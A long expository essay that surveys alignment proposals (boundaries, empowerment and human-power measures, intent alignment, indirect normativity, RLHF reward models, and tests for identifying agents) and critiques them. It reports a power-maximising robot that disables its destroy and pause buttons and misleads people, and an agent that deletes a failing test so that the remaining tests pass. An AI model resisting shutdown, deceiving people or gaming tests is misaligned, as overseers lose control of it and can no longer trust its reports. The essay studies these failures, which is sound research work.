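In the same discussion, a commenter asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary by infecting it. Viruses generally don't break through the membrane, because the cell lets them in. The cell also lets nutrients in, and the commenter could not say how the two cases differ without referring to preferences.

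Critch's formula does not reliably separate viruses from nutrients, because the result depends on how much detail P contains. If P specifies exactly which particles are attached to the cell's receptors, it already accounts for what enters, and infiltration is zero for both. If P specifies only that a receptor is occupied, knowing which particle is outside helps us predict what will happen inside, and infiltration is positive. But mutual information measures only how much we learn, not whether the particle helps or harms the cell. If half the particles are viruses and half are sugar, finding out which one has arrived gives us one bit in either case.

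davidad's test works better. A model of a healthy cell still predicts well after sugar arrives, but it predicts badly once a virus has taken over and the cell has begun to make more viruses. We can therefore tell the two apart without saying what the cell wants. The test relies on a model of how cells normally behave, however, and somebody has to decide which cells are normal. If nearly every cell in the sample carried a dormant virus, it would be the cure that made the model's predictions worse.

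We could instead say that infection is a violation because the cell eventually bursts, whereas nutrients help it stay in one piece. This doesn't mention preferences either, but it assumes that staying in one piece is what matters, which is reasonable for a cell but often wrong for a person. Someone with a tumour may want a surgeon to cut them open, and an overzealous protector would stop the operation. davidad therefore wants what he calls boundary protocols, under which people can consent to having a boundary crossed. He attributes the idea to Critch and doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

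Consent requires much less than a utility function, since the patient only says yes or no to one operation. But the answer matters because it expresses what the patient wants, and an AI would have to distinguish real consent from a yes given under pressure or by mistake. Boundaries therefore still depend on some kind of preference when they apply to people, though they don't require a ranking of all outcomes.

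### Preferences about Steve

Another commenter described a way to hurt a man called Steve without piercing his boundary. Bob, who knows Steve well, creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer without ever telling Steve. Designers could add a rule against this, but a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find gaps that no human had thought of.

The commenter was more concerned with how an AI might come to want this. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and reasoned better. If a few fanatics who think heretics deserve torture dominated the result, the AI would adopt their preferences about Steve, and he would have had no meaningful say. The commenter proposed giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. A boundary rule based on this proposal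 would have to cover the AI's goals as well as its actions.

This is a good argument against relying on boundaries to restrain an AI that already intends to harm someone. It is weaker against davidad's approach, which keeps the capable AI in a box and checks each plan before anyone carries it out. The proposed extension is also hard to make precise. Designers would have to decide which preferences are about Steve, and a preference about the climate or his children's school affects him too. They would also have to find out which of these preferences he would accept, so the extension would still depend on some of his own preferences.

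A different commenter doubted that any definition could succeed. A narrow boundary leaves easy ways to torture someone without crossing it. A boundary wide enough to include everything that matters to a person would overlap with everybody else's, so people would cross it all the time. Someone replied, correctly, that this was a suspicion about all possible definitions and not a proof, but no definition proposed so far avoids both problems.

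### Empowerment

A boundary rule tells an AI what not to do. Empowerment gives it something to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, and Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the current situation, A is a sequence of actions of a fixed length, and S′ is the resulting situation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing A at random. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the person can reach.

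Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person two destinations, or 1 bit if we ignore the option of staying put. Opening only the fourth door and one of the two that share a destination gives the person the same two destinations. The robot can work this out without knowing where the person wants to go.

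They compared this approach with goal inference on a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and only the assistant could move them. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates that include it | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
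| Infer the goal from two candidates that do not include it | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infer the goal from all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increase empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

When goal inference failed, it was because the assistant had put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block. But when the assistant had a short, correct list of goals, the person reached the goal faster with goal inference than with empowerment.

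Du and colleagues also tested twenty people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. Each person played with a copilot that could change their inputs. Participants landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent of the time with one that had learned to increase empowerment. They agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

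Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right place, although they could not see where it was. The second received a small bonus for empowerment, estimated roughly by how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random flights. If the bonus was too large, the copilot took over and hovered. The study therefore supports adding empowerment to an existing goal but gives a reason not to pursue empowerment alone.

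### Helpers that learn by watching

To compute empowerment, an assistant has to simulate what a person could do. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes measures that an assistant can estimate by watching the other agent, called the leader. One counts the situations the leader can reach in a given number of steps. Another uses the entropy of those situations, which also reflects how likely each one is. The simplest uses the entropy of the leader's next action.

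In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead. In another, the apple lay in a dead end and the leader needed no help. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but gave the future a lot of weight blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had few options inside. A helper that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

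The simplest measure did well in harder games. In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper trained only to increase the leader's choice earned the leader about as much reward as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's choice gives feedback at every step, while the reward changes mainly when someone catches the leader.

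However, this measure is also high when someone is undecided. A person who is equally likely to go in any of four directions scores 2 bits, while a person walking straight to the station scores 0. A helper could therefore raise a person's score by making them less sure where they were going.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also use a person's actual behaviour. Their effective empowerment measures how much the person's present action reveals about a situation some random number of steps later, and adds this up over time. They prove that

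√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β measures how reliably the person chooses well, as before. A person with high effective empowerment must therefore also do well on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations, that every situation is reachable and that the measure looks far enough ahead. The average is over all these possible goals, so the theorem does not guarantee that an assistant helps someone with one particular goal.

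Myers and colleagues tested their method in three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with a program that imitated human players rather than with real people. Their assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random. An assistant that inferred the reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2. Because it did no better than the random assistant in the second and third kitchens, beating it is weak evidence against goal inference in general.

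*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and then stop. It writes the routine parts and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This avoids guessing the programmer's goal, but it treats predictable code as unimportant, so the assistant may write the usual code when the programmer wants something unusual.

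These methods help one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can leave a bystander worse off, in a position where all of the bystander's actions lead to the same future. An AI that serves many people needs a way to weigh their options against one another.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from the goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of situations, and C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. The person's power, in bits, is

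power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum is over all possible goals. Values of ζ above 1 favour reliable options. For example, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who must choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different goals, can attain four goals with probability ½ each. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham combine several people by giving each a score of −1/X, where X is the sum inside the logarithm, and adding the scores. If Ann and Ben can each attain two goals for certain, each scores −½ and the total is −1. If the AI takes away one of Ann's options, her score becomes −1 and the total is below −1 however many options Ben gains, so the AI cannot justify taking Ann's last real choice by giving more to Ben.

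They tested the measure in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result is encouraging, but it covers one very simple problem, and a grid with only one person can't test the rule about Ann and Ben.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive much of this from axioms. Under one axiom, adding an unattainable goal leaves a person's power unchanged. Under another, if two parts of a person's life don't interact, the person's total power is the sum of their power in each. Heitzig and Potham discount goals that take longer to attain. The axioms alone did not determine the formula for C, so they chose the simplest one that fitted.

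The robot never forms beliefs about what a person actually wants, but it needs a model of what the person would do for each goal they might have. Armstrong and Mindermann call this model a planner. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a reward function but still has to choose a planner, and the person's behaviour doesn't determine which planner is correct. Observers who watch the same games will conclude that the chess player has very little power if they assume an indifferent planner, under which he would make the same moves whatever he wanted, and much more power if they assume he is fairly competent.

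The original measure of empowerment doesn't require this choice because it covers every way of acting. It counts a situation as reachable even if the person would never find the way there.

### When people want fewer options

The main objection to all these measures is that people often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. Having a child will leave the family fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to keep the couple childless. If the number of possible holidays falls from eight to two, this part of their empowerment drops from 3 bits to 1. Myers and colleagues call this problem perhaps the main risk of their approach, and their method does not remove it.

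Franzmeyer and colleagues reply that having more choice helps with most goals, though not all. They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter one of two sets of futures. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, entering the larger set is better for most reward functions. This justifies increasing someone's options when nothing is known about what they want, but it is a poor reason to do so for a couple who have just said they want a child.

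Heitzig and Potham answer part of the objection by taking human error into account. If a person chooses among k options and sometimes picks the wrong one, adding options eventually reduces their power. For a standard model of such errors, the best number is

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and their suggested value of ζ = 2, the robot offers 19 options, which is still a lot. In the same model, the person would pick the option they want 95 per cent of the time from two options but only 53 per cent of the time from 19, so the robot would not seem very helpful. Designers could choose a larger ζ, but then they would be deciding how much variety someone should give up for reliability, and people have preferences about that.

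The measure also gives the robot a reason to ask before it obeys an irreversible order. If a person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent, asking for one confirmation raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 89 to 96 per cent. Asking again would lower it slightly, so the robot asks only once. It eventually obeys, because an order it never carried out would not give the person any power.

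This helps the couple, because being able to have a child is one of their options. But Heitzig and Potham also say the robot will give someone the means to harm themselves only if it expects that they probably won't use them. The robot weighs the option against the power the person might lose later, and it would assess the couple's choice in the same way. The formula does not distinguish between losing later options through self-harm and losing them by starting a family.

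The measure can also make the robot protect itself. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it estimates that its help is valuable enough, it may also disable the pause button. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But people who want to switch off a machine may have good reasons that the formula leaves out.

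Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. In their grid, goal inference worked better than empowerment when the list of goals was short and correct. Heitzig and Potham describe one way to combine them. The robot would start with no view about which goals a person has, give more weight to some as it learned, and use those weights when it calculated the person's power. It could then recognise that the couple's wish for a child matters more than most of their other options. But to learn those weights from the couple's behaviour, it would need assumptions about how well they pursue their goals.

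## Fourth position: point a capable AI at people and leave preferences to it

Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a designer to specify how people turn their goals into actions. Rohin Shah expected a capable AI to work out things like this itself. In the 2019 thread, he suggested that designers might instead have a theory of optimisation and agents, and a way to point an AI's optimisation at people so that it is "trying to help the human". Depending on the details, he could imagine being confident enough to turn that system on without anyone first defining human preferences.

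Shah distinguished between building an explicit preference-learning system and having a generally capable system learn preferences. In an explicit system, designers write down what counts as a preference and how to infer it. Shah agreed that this is difficult because of the theorem that the same behaviour can fit any goals. But he did not think it would be difficult for a generally capable system to learn what people want while learning about everything else.

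Shah did not accept the argument that any very capable AI must behave like an expected utility maximiser, so that designers will have to find the right utility function anyway. His view still leaves designers with the problem of motivation, since an AI might understand people's wishes perfectly and have no inclination to fulfil them.

### Worley's reply: "help" hides a theory of preferences

Gordon Worley, who was working on a theory of preferences himself, thought Shah was shifting the problem to the AI instead of solving it. The plan assumes that people can keep a superintelligent AI on their side long enough for it to work out what they want. Worley argued that they would need at least enough theory to judge whether its answer would satisfy them. He compared the present understanding of values to the foundations of mathematics 120 years earlier, which worked until someone pushed them too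 far.

A theory of optimisation did not reassure him, because the AI might still optimise for something people didn't want. He thought any theory that ruled this out would have to contain an account of "want".

Shah answered that the theory and its implementation were supposed to ensure that all of the AI's optimisation went towards helping. If some of it could go elsewhere, he said, the designers did not yet have the right theory. He admitted that his proposal left a lot unexplained in the words "optimization", "try" and "help", and some in "human". He said someone could argue that any workable definition of "help" requires a definition of "want", but he did not find this obvious.

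The first part of Shah's answer describes what success would mean, but gives no reason to think designers can achieve it without a theory of preferences. The empowerment experiments offer some support for what he says about the meaning of "help", since an assistant can give someone more options without knowing their goals. But the same approach went wrong for the couple who wanted a child. Although helping people in general does seem to involve their preferences, that doesn't mean designers need a theory of those preferences, just as a good friend can help without one.

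Worley also compared Shah's view to the old belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be nice to people. The comparison is unfair, because Shah did not expect intelligence to produce good motives. Shah also pointed out that even if a good future requires people to work out their preferences, they may not have to do so before they build the AI.

By the end, the two disagreed only about whether a theory of preferences is necessary. Shah was happy for some people to work on one but saw no reason to put it ahead of other problems, such as detecting optimisation. Worley still thought a theory was necessary. He said his reasons rested partly on deeper beliefs he had not managed to make explicit.

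### Armstrong's reply: there is no such fact to learn

Armstrong said his own agenda aimed at an AI with an incentive to discover and satisfy human preferences. He thought the theorem made building one far from trivial without a grounded definition of preference. Shah then asked him to imagine a superintelligent AI whose makers had never thought about grounded preferences. Shah suggested that it would still know what people would want it to do, even if it did something else.

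Armstrong thought it would not. He thought the AI could know what people say they want, or what they would agree they want after reflection. But "what humans want" is not a defined fact about people or the world unless someone adds assumptions that observation can't establish. His comment was the last in that part of the thread.

Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant every Sunday to wake her at six for a run. Every morning she turns off the alarm and goes back to sleep. If she thought about it calmly for an hour, she would decide to get up at seven and walk. The AI can predict all of this. Armstrong holds that no further fact settles which of the three Maria really wants, and that more intelligence would not help the AI find one.

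A defender of Shah could reply that Maria's friends are in the same position and often manage to help her. They have learned from other people when to take a resolution seriously and when to let it drop. How people make these judgements is a fact about them that an AI could also learn, and it would then have the normative assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Someone would still have to decide that the AI should act on those judgements, so Armstrong is right that an assumption is needed. But it might be a short one that relies on what the AI has learned, rather than a detailed procedure for synthesis. This approach is harder to apply where people have no settled way of judging, because the AI would have nothing to learn.

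In Shah's own experiments with simulated agents, one system predicted the agents well but inferred almost useless rewards. This is a reason for caution about the easy half of his distinction, because an AI that predicts people well may have no separate representation of their goals for designers to point to.

### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had proposed a closely related view a year before the thread. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. This is now known as intent alignment, the name he uses in an interview with AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge. If the AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned.

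An aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask about fruit. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that H prefers apples, and that the right fruit is worth 10 to H and the wrong fruit nothing. Buying apples without asking is worth 7 on average. If being interrupted is worth −1 to H, asking is worth 9, so the AI should ask. If H is busy and the interruption is worth −4, asking is worth only 6, so the AI should just buy apples. Although the AI can begin without knowing what H prefers, to act sensibly it needs estimates of how much H cares about fruit and about being left alone.

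Intent alignment therefore leaves the AI to discover the content of H's preferences. But Christiano considers the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and says that clarifying its meaning well enough to guide an AI is part of the alignment problem. On this point he is closer to Worley than Shah is.

Someone has to give "what people want" at least some definite meaning. Suppose an assistant gets one point for each thing a man has that he mildly wants, and two points for each that he strongly wants. He mildly wants orchids, which are hard to grow, and the assistant can earn 20 points by providing 20. If it can make him crave pebbles instead, it can provide 30 and earn 60 points. The man ends up with what he strongly wants, but few people would call this help. Someone has to specify that the assistant should serve the wishes he had before it interfered, or give it a motive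 that already excludes such interference.

Supporters of the indirect approach also have a good reply to the worry that human values are fragile and that leaving one out of a list could ruin the future. An AI instructed to do whatever people want, and to ask them when the time comes, can recover from an omission that would be permanent in a fixed list.

An AI with good intentions could still cause a disaster. Christiano acknowledges that an aligned AI might accidentally build an unaligned one. In a discussion of his essay, a critic worried that an AI sincerely trying to help could produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. If people accepted those arguments, their wishes would change, and an AI that followed their wishes would then act on the mistake.

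### Indirect normativity

Christiano had earlier tried to define the goal precisely while leaving its content for later. He used indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal instead of stating the goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to AI control.

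The construction first specifies a person by her inputs and outputs, such as what she sees on a screen and what she types in response. This description should also determine how she would respond to other inputs. The construction then places her in a hypothetical environment with powerful computers and as much time as she needs to think about what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever she eventually decides on.

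Nobody has to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares its result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. An AI could still make reasonable guesses about the result. It might be confident that she would not choose to starve everyone long before it could predict her views on population ethics.

But specifying the person raises the same difficulty as finding her in a physical model. One natural method is to take the shortest program f such that

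f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every recorded input xᵢ and output yᵢ.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, explains why this may not isolate the person. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of her behaviour will consist mostly of that description. Suppose the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe take 10,000 bits to describe, and another 1,000 bits specify where to find her keyboard. A model of her brain alone might take trillions. The shortest program would then simulate the whole universe and read off what she types. It would match every record, but to learn how she would answer a question nobody ever asked her, someone would have to alter the simulated universe so that the question reached her, which requires knowing which part of it she is.

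Even with a perfect model of her, the designers would have to choose whose brain to use, what environment to put it in and how long to let it think. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these technical settings conceal ethical decisions. For example, people may be less charitable when they are hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but being able to go hungry may also be part of why they sympathise with others. Christiano would let the deliberation continue until it has probably converged. This helps if different settings lead to the same conclusions, but what the deliberation converges on could depend on the settings.

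Other critics asked whether the AI could influence the answer. The AI would prefer the simulated woman to choose a goal that is easy to achieve, and it might affect her choice if she reasoned about what it would do or ran a copy of it. Christiano replied that her deliberation should begin without input from the AI. She might later decide to consult a powerful AI inside the simulation, but only once she knew how to do so safely. This relies heavily on her judgement, as does the whole proposal.

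*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* makes a more practical objection. An AI of this kind seems to need superhuman power before it can solve the philosophical problems on which its goal depends, so it would be most dangerous while it still understood its goal poorly. Christiano's reply to a similar concern is that an AI uncertain about the outcome of reflection will act sensibly in light of that uncertainty. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he also proposes applying the reflection to actions instead of whole worlds:

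U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The reflection would then have to include predicting the consequences of each action, but only as well as the AI can, because consequences the AI cannot predict would not affect its choice.

A later version replaces the simulated philosopher with a chain of real people. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a forum discussion, quotes the proposal from the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Under this proposal, a person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours and which people they would trust to make later decisions. By default they choose their own near-future self. Whoever they choose then chooses a successor, and the chain continues until it reaches someone wise enough to evaluate the distant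 future.

This avoids asking an AI to predict a human who has spent centuries alone with a computer, but it creates a new problem. If people later in the chain realise that an early decision was a mistake, reporting it could lead the AI to choose a different future in which they never exist. A defender of the proposal admitted that it was unclear how to handle this.

Both versions only postpone specifying preferences. The person's deliberation eventually produces the utility function, doing the work that Armstrong assigns to a synthesis procedure. Armstrong's example of a proxy, a virtual Bostrom left in a room for 500 years, fairly describes the 2012 version. Whether that version avoids the need for his agenda depends on whether people can resolve their own contradictions better than a procedure could.

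### Reward models as a crude synthesis

Language models might seem to have settled the argument in Shah's favour. Their developers train them to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people want, without first defining what a preference is. A chatbot can usually explain that someone who asks for a failing software test to "go away" wants the fault fixed, not the test deleted.

However, developers commonly add an explicit stage of preference learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a textbook chapter from Manning explains, people compare or rate a model's answers. A reward model learns to predict those judgements, and its scores then guide further training. The usual formula for comparisons is

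P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score of an answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. This is a crude version of Armstrong's synthesis, because it turns many comparisons into a single utility function. It has no separate place for meta-preferences, and it usually combines the judgements of many people, whereas Armstrong wanted to begin with one.

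Suppose the raters compare three answers to a medical question. Sixty per cent of them like the blunt answer best, then the gentle one, then the vague one. The other 40 per cent prefer the gentle answer to the vague one and the vague one to the blunt one. If the raters compare every pair equally often, and the reward model doesn't know which group a rater belongs to, the best fit is:

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
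|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% | 0 |
| Gentle | 70% | 0.31 |
| Vague | 20% | −1.24 |

The gentle answer gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose it over the blunt one, although 60 per cent prefer the blunt one. The gentle answer gets extra wins because everybody prefers it to the vague one. If the developers had left out the vague answer, the blunt one would have come first. Armstrong's plain weighted sum had a similar fault.

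Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, argues that every technical choice in such a system is also a choice about values. The method for selecting comparisons, for instance, determines who gets asked. *Preference Learning in Alignment* describes a partial remedy: the reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In the medical example, that range could show that people disagree strongly about the blunt answer. The developers would still have to decide whether to favour the majority, avoid upsetting the minority or find out which kind of patient was asking.

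A chatbot trained this way combines Shah's route with Armstrong's, so its success does not clearly vindicate either. Shah's defenders can argue that the language model understands a great deal about people and that the comparisons merely direct it to use that knowledge. Armstrong's can say that the comparisons define what the model will treat as good. The two interpretations differ most over situations that no rater has considered. According to Manning's chapter, RLHF in practice deals with manageable problems of style and performance, and does not try to resolve the full complexity of human values. Everyday success is therefore weak evidence about those situations.

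### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A language model can predict a person's next words and correctly describe what they want, yet still act against those wishes. The coding assistant that learned to empower programmers needed only the ability to predict.

The gap between stating what a user wants and acting on it matters more for Shah's view. Suppose researchers describe 100 situations to a model and ask what the user would want, then put the model in the same situations and watch what it does. If it answers correctly in 95 cases but does what the user wants in only 70, ignorance can explain at most 5 of the 30 failures. In the rest, the model could state what the user wanted but did something else. The results wouldn't show why. The model might have failed to apply its knowledge to the task, or its training might have rewarded something different.

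RLHF can produce a difference of this kind. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software, and the agent deletes the failing test. A rater who sees only that the remaining tests pass may give it a high score, which makes the agent more likely to delete tests again. If someone asks the agent whether programmers want their tests deleted, it may still answer no, because the training didn't involve that question.

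ARC's plan addresses this case. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, ARC hopes to train AI systems based on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the overseers know everything the AI knows, this is ordinary RLHF. It becomes a problem when the AI knows something they don't, such as what happened to the test. ELK is meant to reveal that knowledge before the overseers rate the action.

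This supports Shah's view that an AI may know more about what people would want than its designers could specify. But his proposal also needs a way to turn that knowledge into a motive, which RLHF does through human comparisons and a fitted score. Avoiding an explicit synthesis requires another way to point the AI at people.

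## Can agents be identified without already attributing goals?

An AI that helps, protects or empowers people needs a way to tell people from everything else. The imagined solution.py did this by looking for subsystems that fit a utility function. If every workable test for an agent relies on goals in a similar way, we can't identify agents first and leave the question of what they want for later. Agent identification would then avoid one method of handling preferences but still depend on preferences in the broad sense.

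The proposed tests differ in how much they assume about goals, and most of them don't settle where an agent ends. For example, suppose a baker named Ruth sells her bread at one of two markets. Every evening someone calls with news, such as a road closure or an upcoming fair. Ruth has a poor memory, so she works out right away which market will have more customers and writes "north" or "south" in a notebook. In the morning she reads the word and goes there. Her husband Owen brings the stall, and they own a small firm with several employees. A search for agents might return Ruth, Ruth together with her notebook, the couple, or the firm.

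### Explaining a system by what it wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what a system will do. One is the physical stance, which means working from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The other is the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks the intentional stance is justified when it helps with prediction.

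*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through three of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally short to state. For a game-playing computer, the intentional stance, which explains behavior by beliefs and goals, is much simpler, since a mechanical description of a strong Go program is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

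Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which is a rule giving an output for each input, or as an agent, which is a goal together with a rate of error. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

odds of agent against device = P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device),

where each probability is an average over many possible agents or devices.

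They tried this on a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. When a triangle went straight to one balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" over "device" by about 940 to 1. A triangle that ran in circles and one that turned whenever it met a wall were both classified as devices. But the balloons were the only goals included, so the calculation did not test whether the triangle that turned at walls was trying to stay near them. Another triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It was classified as an agent if the model allowed for a change of goal, and as a device otherwise.

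This definition explicitly refers to goals and requires a list of them in advance. With unlimited computing power, a longer list would not help much, because anyone can rewrite an agent as a device by attaching a planning program to its goal, which adds only a fixed amount of complexity. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that take a long time to run. Almost everything may then look like an agent, so they also suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for instance twice the usual one. The line between agents and devices then depends partly on the size chosen for that penalty.

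### A system that would have acted differently

A system can serve a purpose by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who considers only what the rock does may mistake it for an agent that wants to stop the water. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

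Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it aims for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. If it aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it aims left. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left most of the time and gives the mouse a chance to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese will start aiming left. It should also aim left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that it usually slips.

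The procedure so far does not mention goals, but some things change with their surroundings for no purpose. To exclude them, the procedure has to establish what a change is for. The experimenter first makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Next, the experimenter removes every effect of the mouse's choice. If the choice still varies with the location of the cheese, it was not varying for the sake of its effects, and it does not count as a decision. The procedure can label something a decision only if it can also label something else as the utility that the decision serves. It therefore finds agents and their goals together, much as one-step identification requires.

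But the procedure reveals very little about those goals. A mouse that was terrified of cheese would also change direction when the cheese moved, and the procedure would attach the same labels. We would know that the mouse's choices depended on where the cheese was, but not whether the mouse wanted it.

Kenton and colleagues support their definition with proofs and worked cases, but no experiments. They prove that the procedure finds the right agents under five assumptions. One is that every agent always chooses its best response, which no person does. Under weaker assumptions the procedure still finds decisions, but it may report some that aren't there.

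The test also gives an unexpected answer for simple machines. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps operating the same way, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

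The mouse either passes Kenton's test or fails it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a measure that comes in degrees. They take a family of models that all pursue the same goal with different levels of skill and find the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score is

max over β of E[log P_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where β is the level of skill, P_β is the probability the model gives to the action, and n is the number of available actions. It measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than a random guess would.

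Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that action a probability of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated policies in a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as the policies became more random. In a second test they made the goal easier by enlarging the target area, and the score for the official goal fell because more policies did well by chance. The score stayed high when they searched over possible goals instead, because the policies always headed for the nearest part of the target and so seemed strongly directed at those few squares. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the policies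 were optimal for.

The definition refers to goals throughout, but again it doesn't require a full account of them. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign would fix this. They also prove that when an agent can affect a distant goal only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer one. If Ruth is saving for a boat, and what she does at the market affects whether she can buy it only through her takings, the measure will show her pursuing takings at least as strongly as the boat, so it can show that she is pursuing something without showing what she ultimately wants.

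The observer must choose which variables could be targets, and a bad choice ruins the result. If the targets include the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, just as a stone satisfies the condition in solution.py. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over variables other than the system's actions. If they leave out the system's real target, though, the score may be misleadingly low.

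### With any goal allowed, or with none

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider an observer who may attribute any goals and beliefs to a system. The observer interprets the system by imagining an environment the system might believe it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best chance of at least one success in that environment.

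Every system has some permissible interpretation as an agent. If the system behaves deterministically, it has one under which no other behaviour is as good as its actual behaviour, because it believes that any single departure would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone hoping to find a feature of behaviour that distinguishes agents. They suspect that such an interpretation is rarely if ever useful, but their framework offers no way to rank one interpretation above another.

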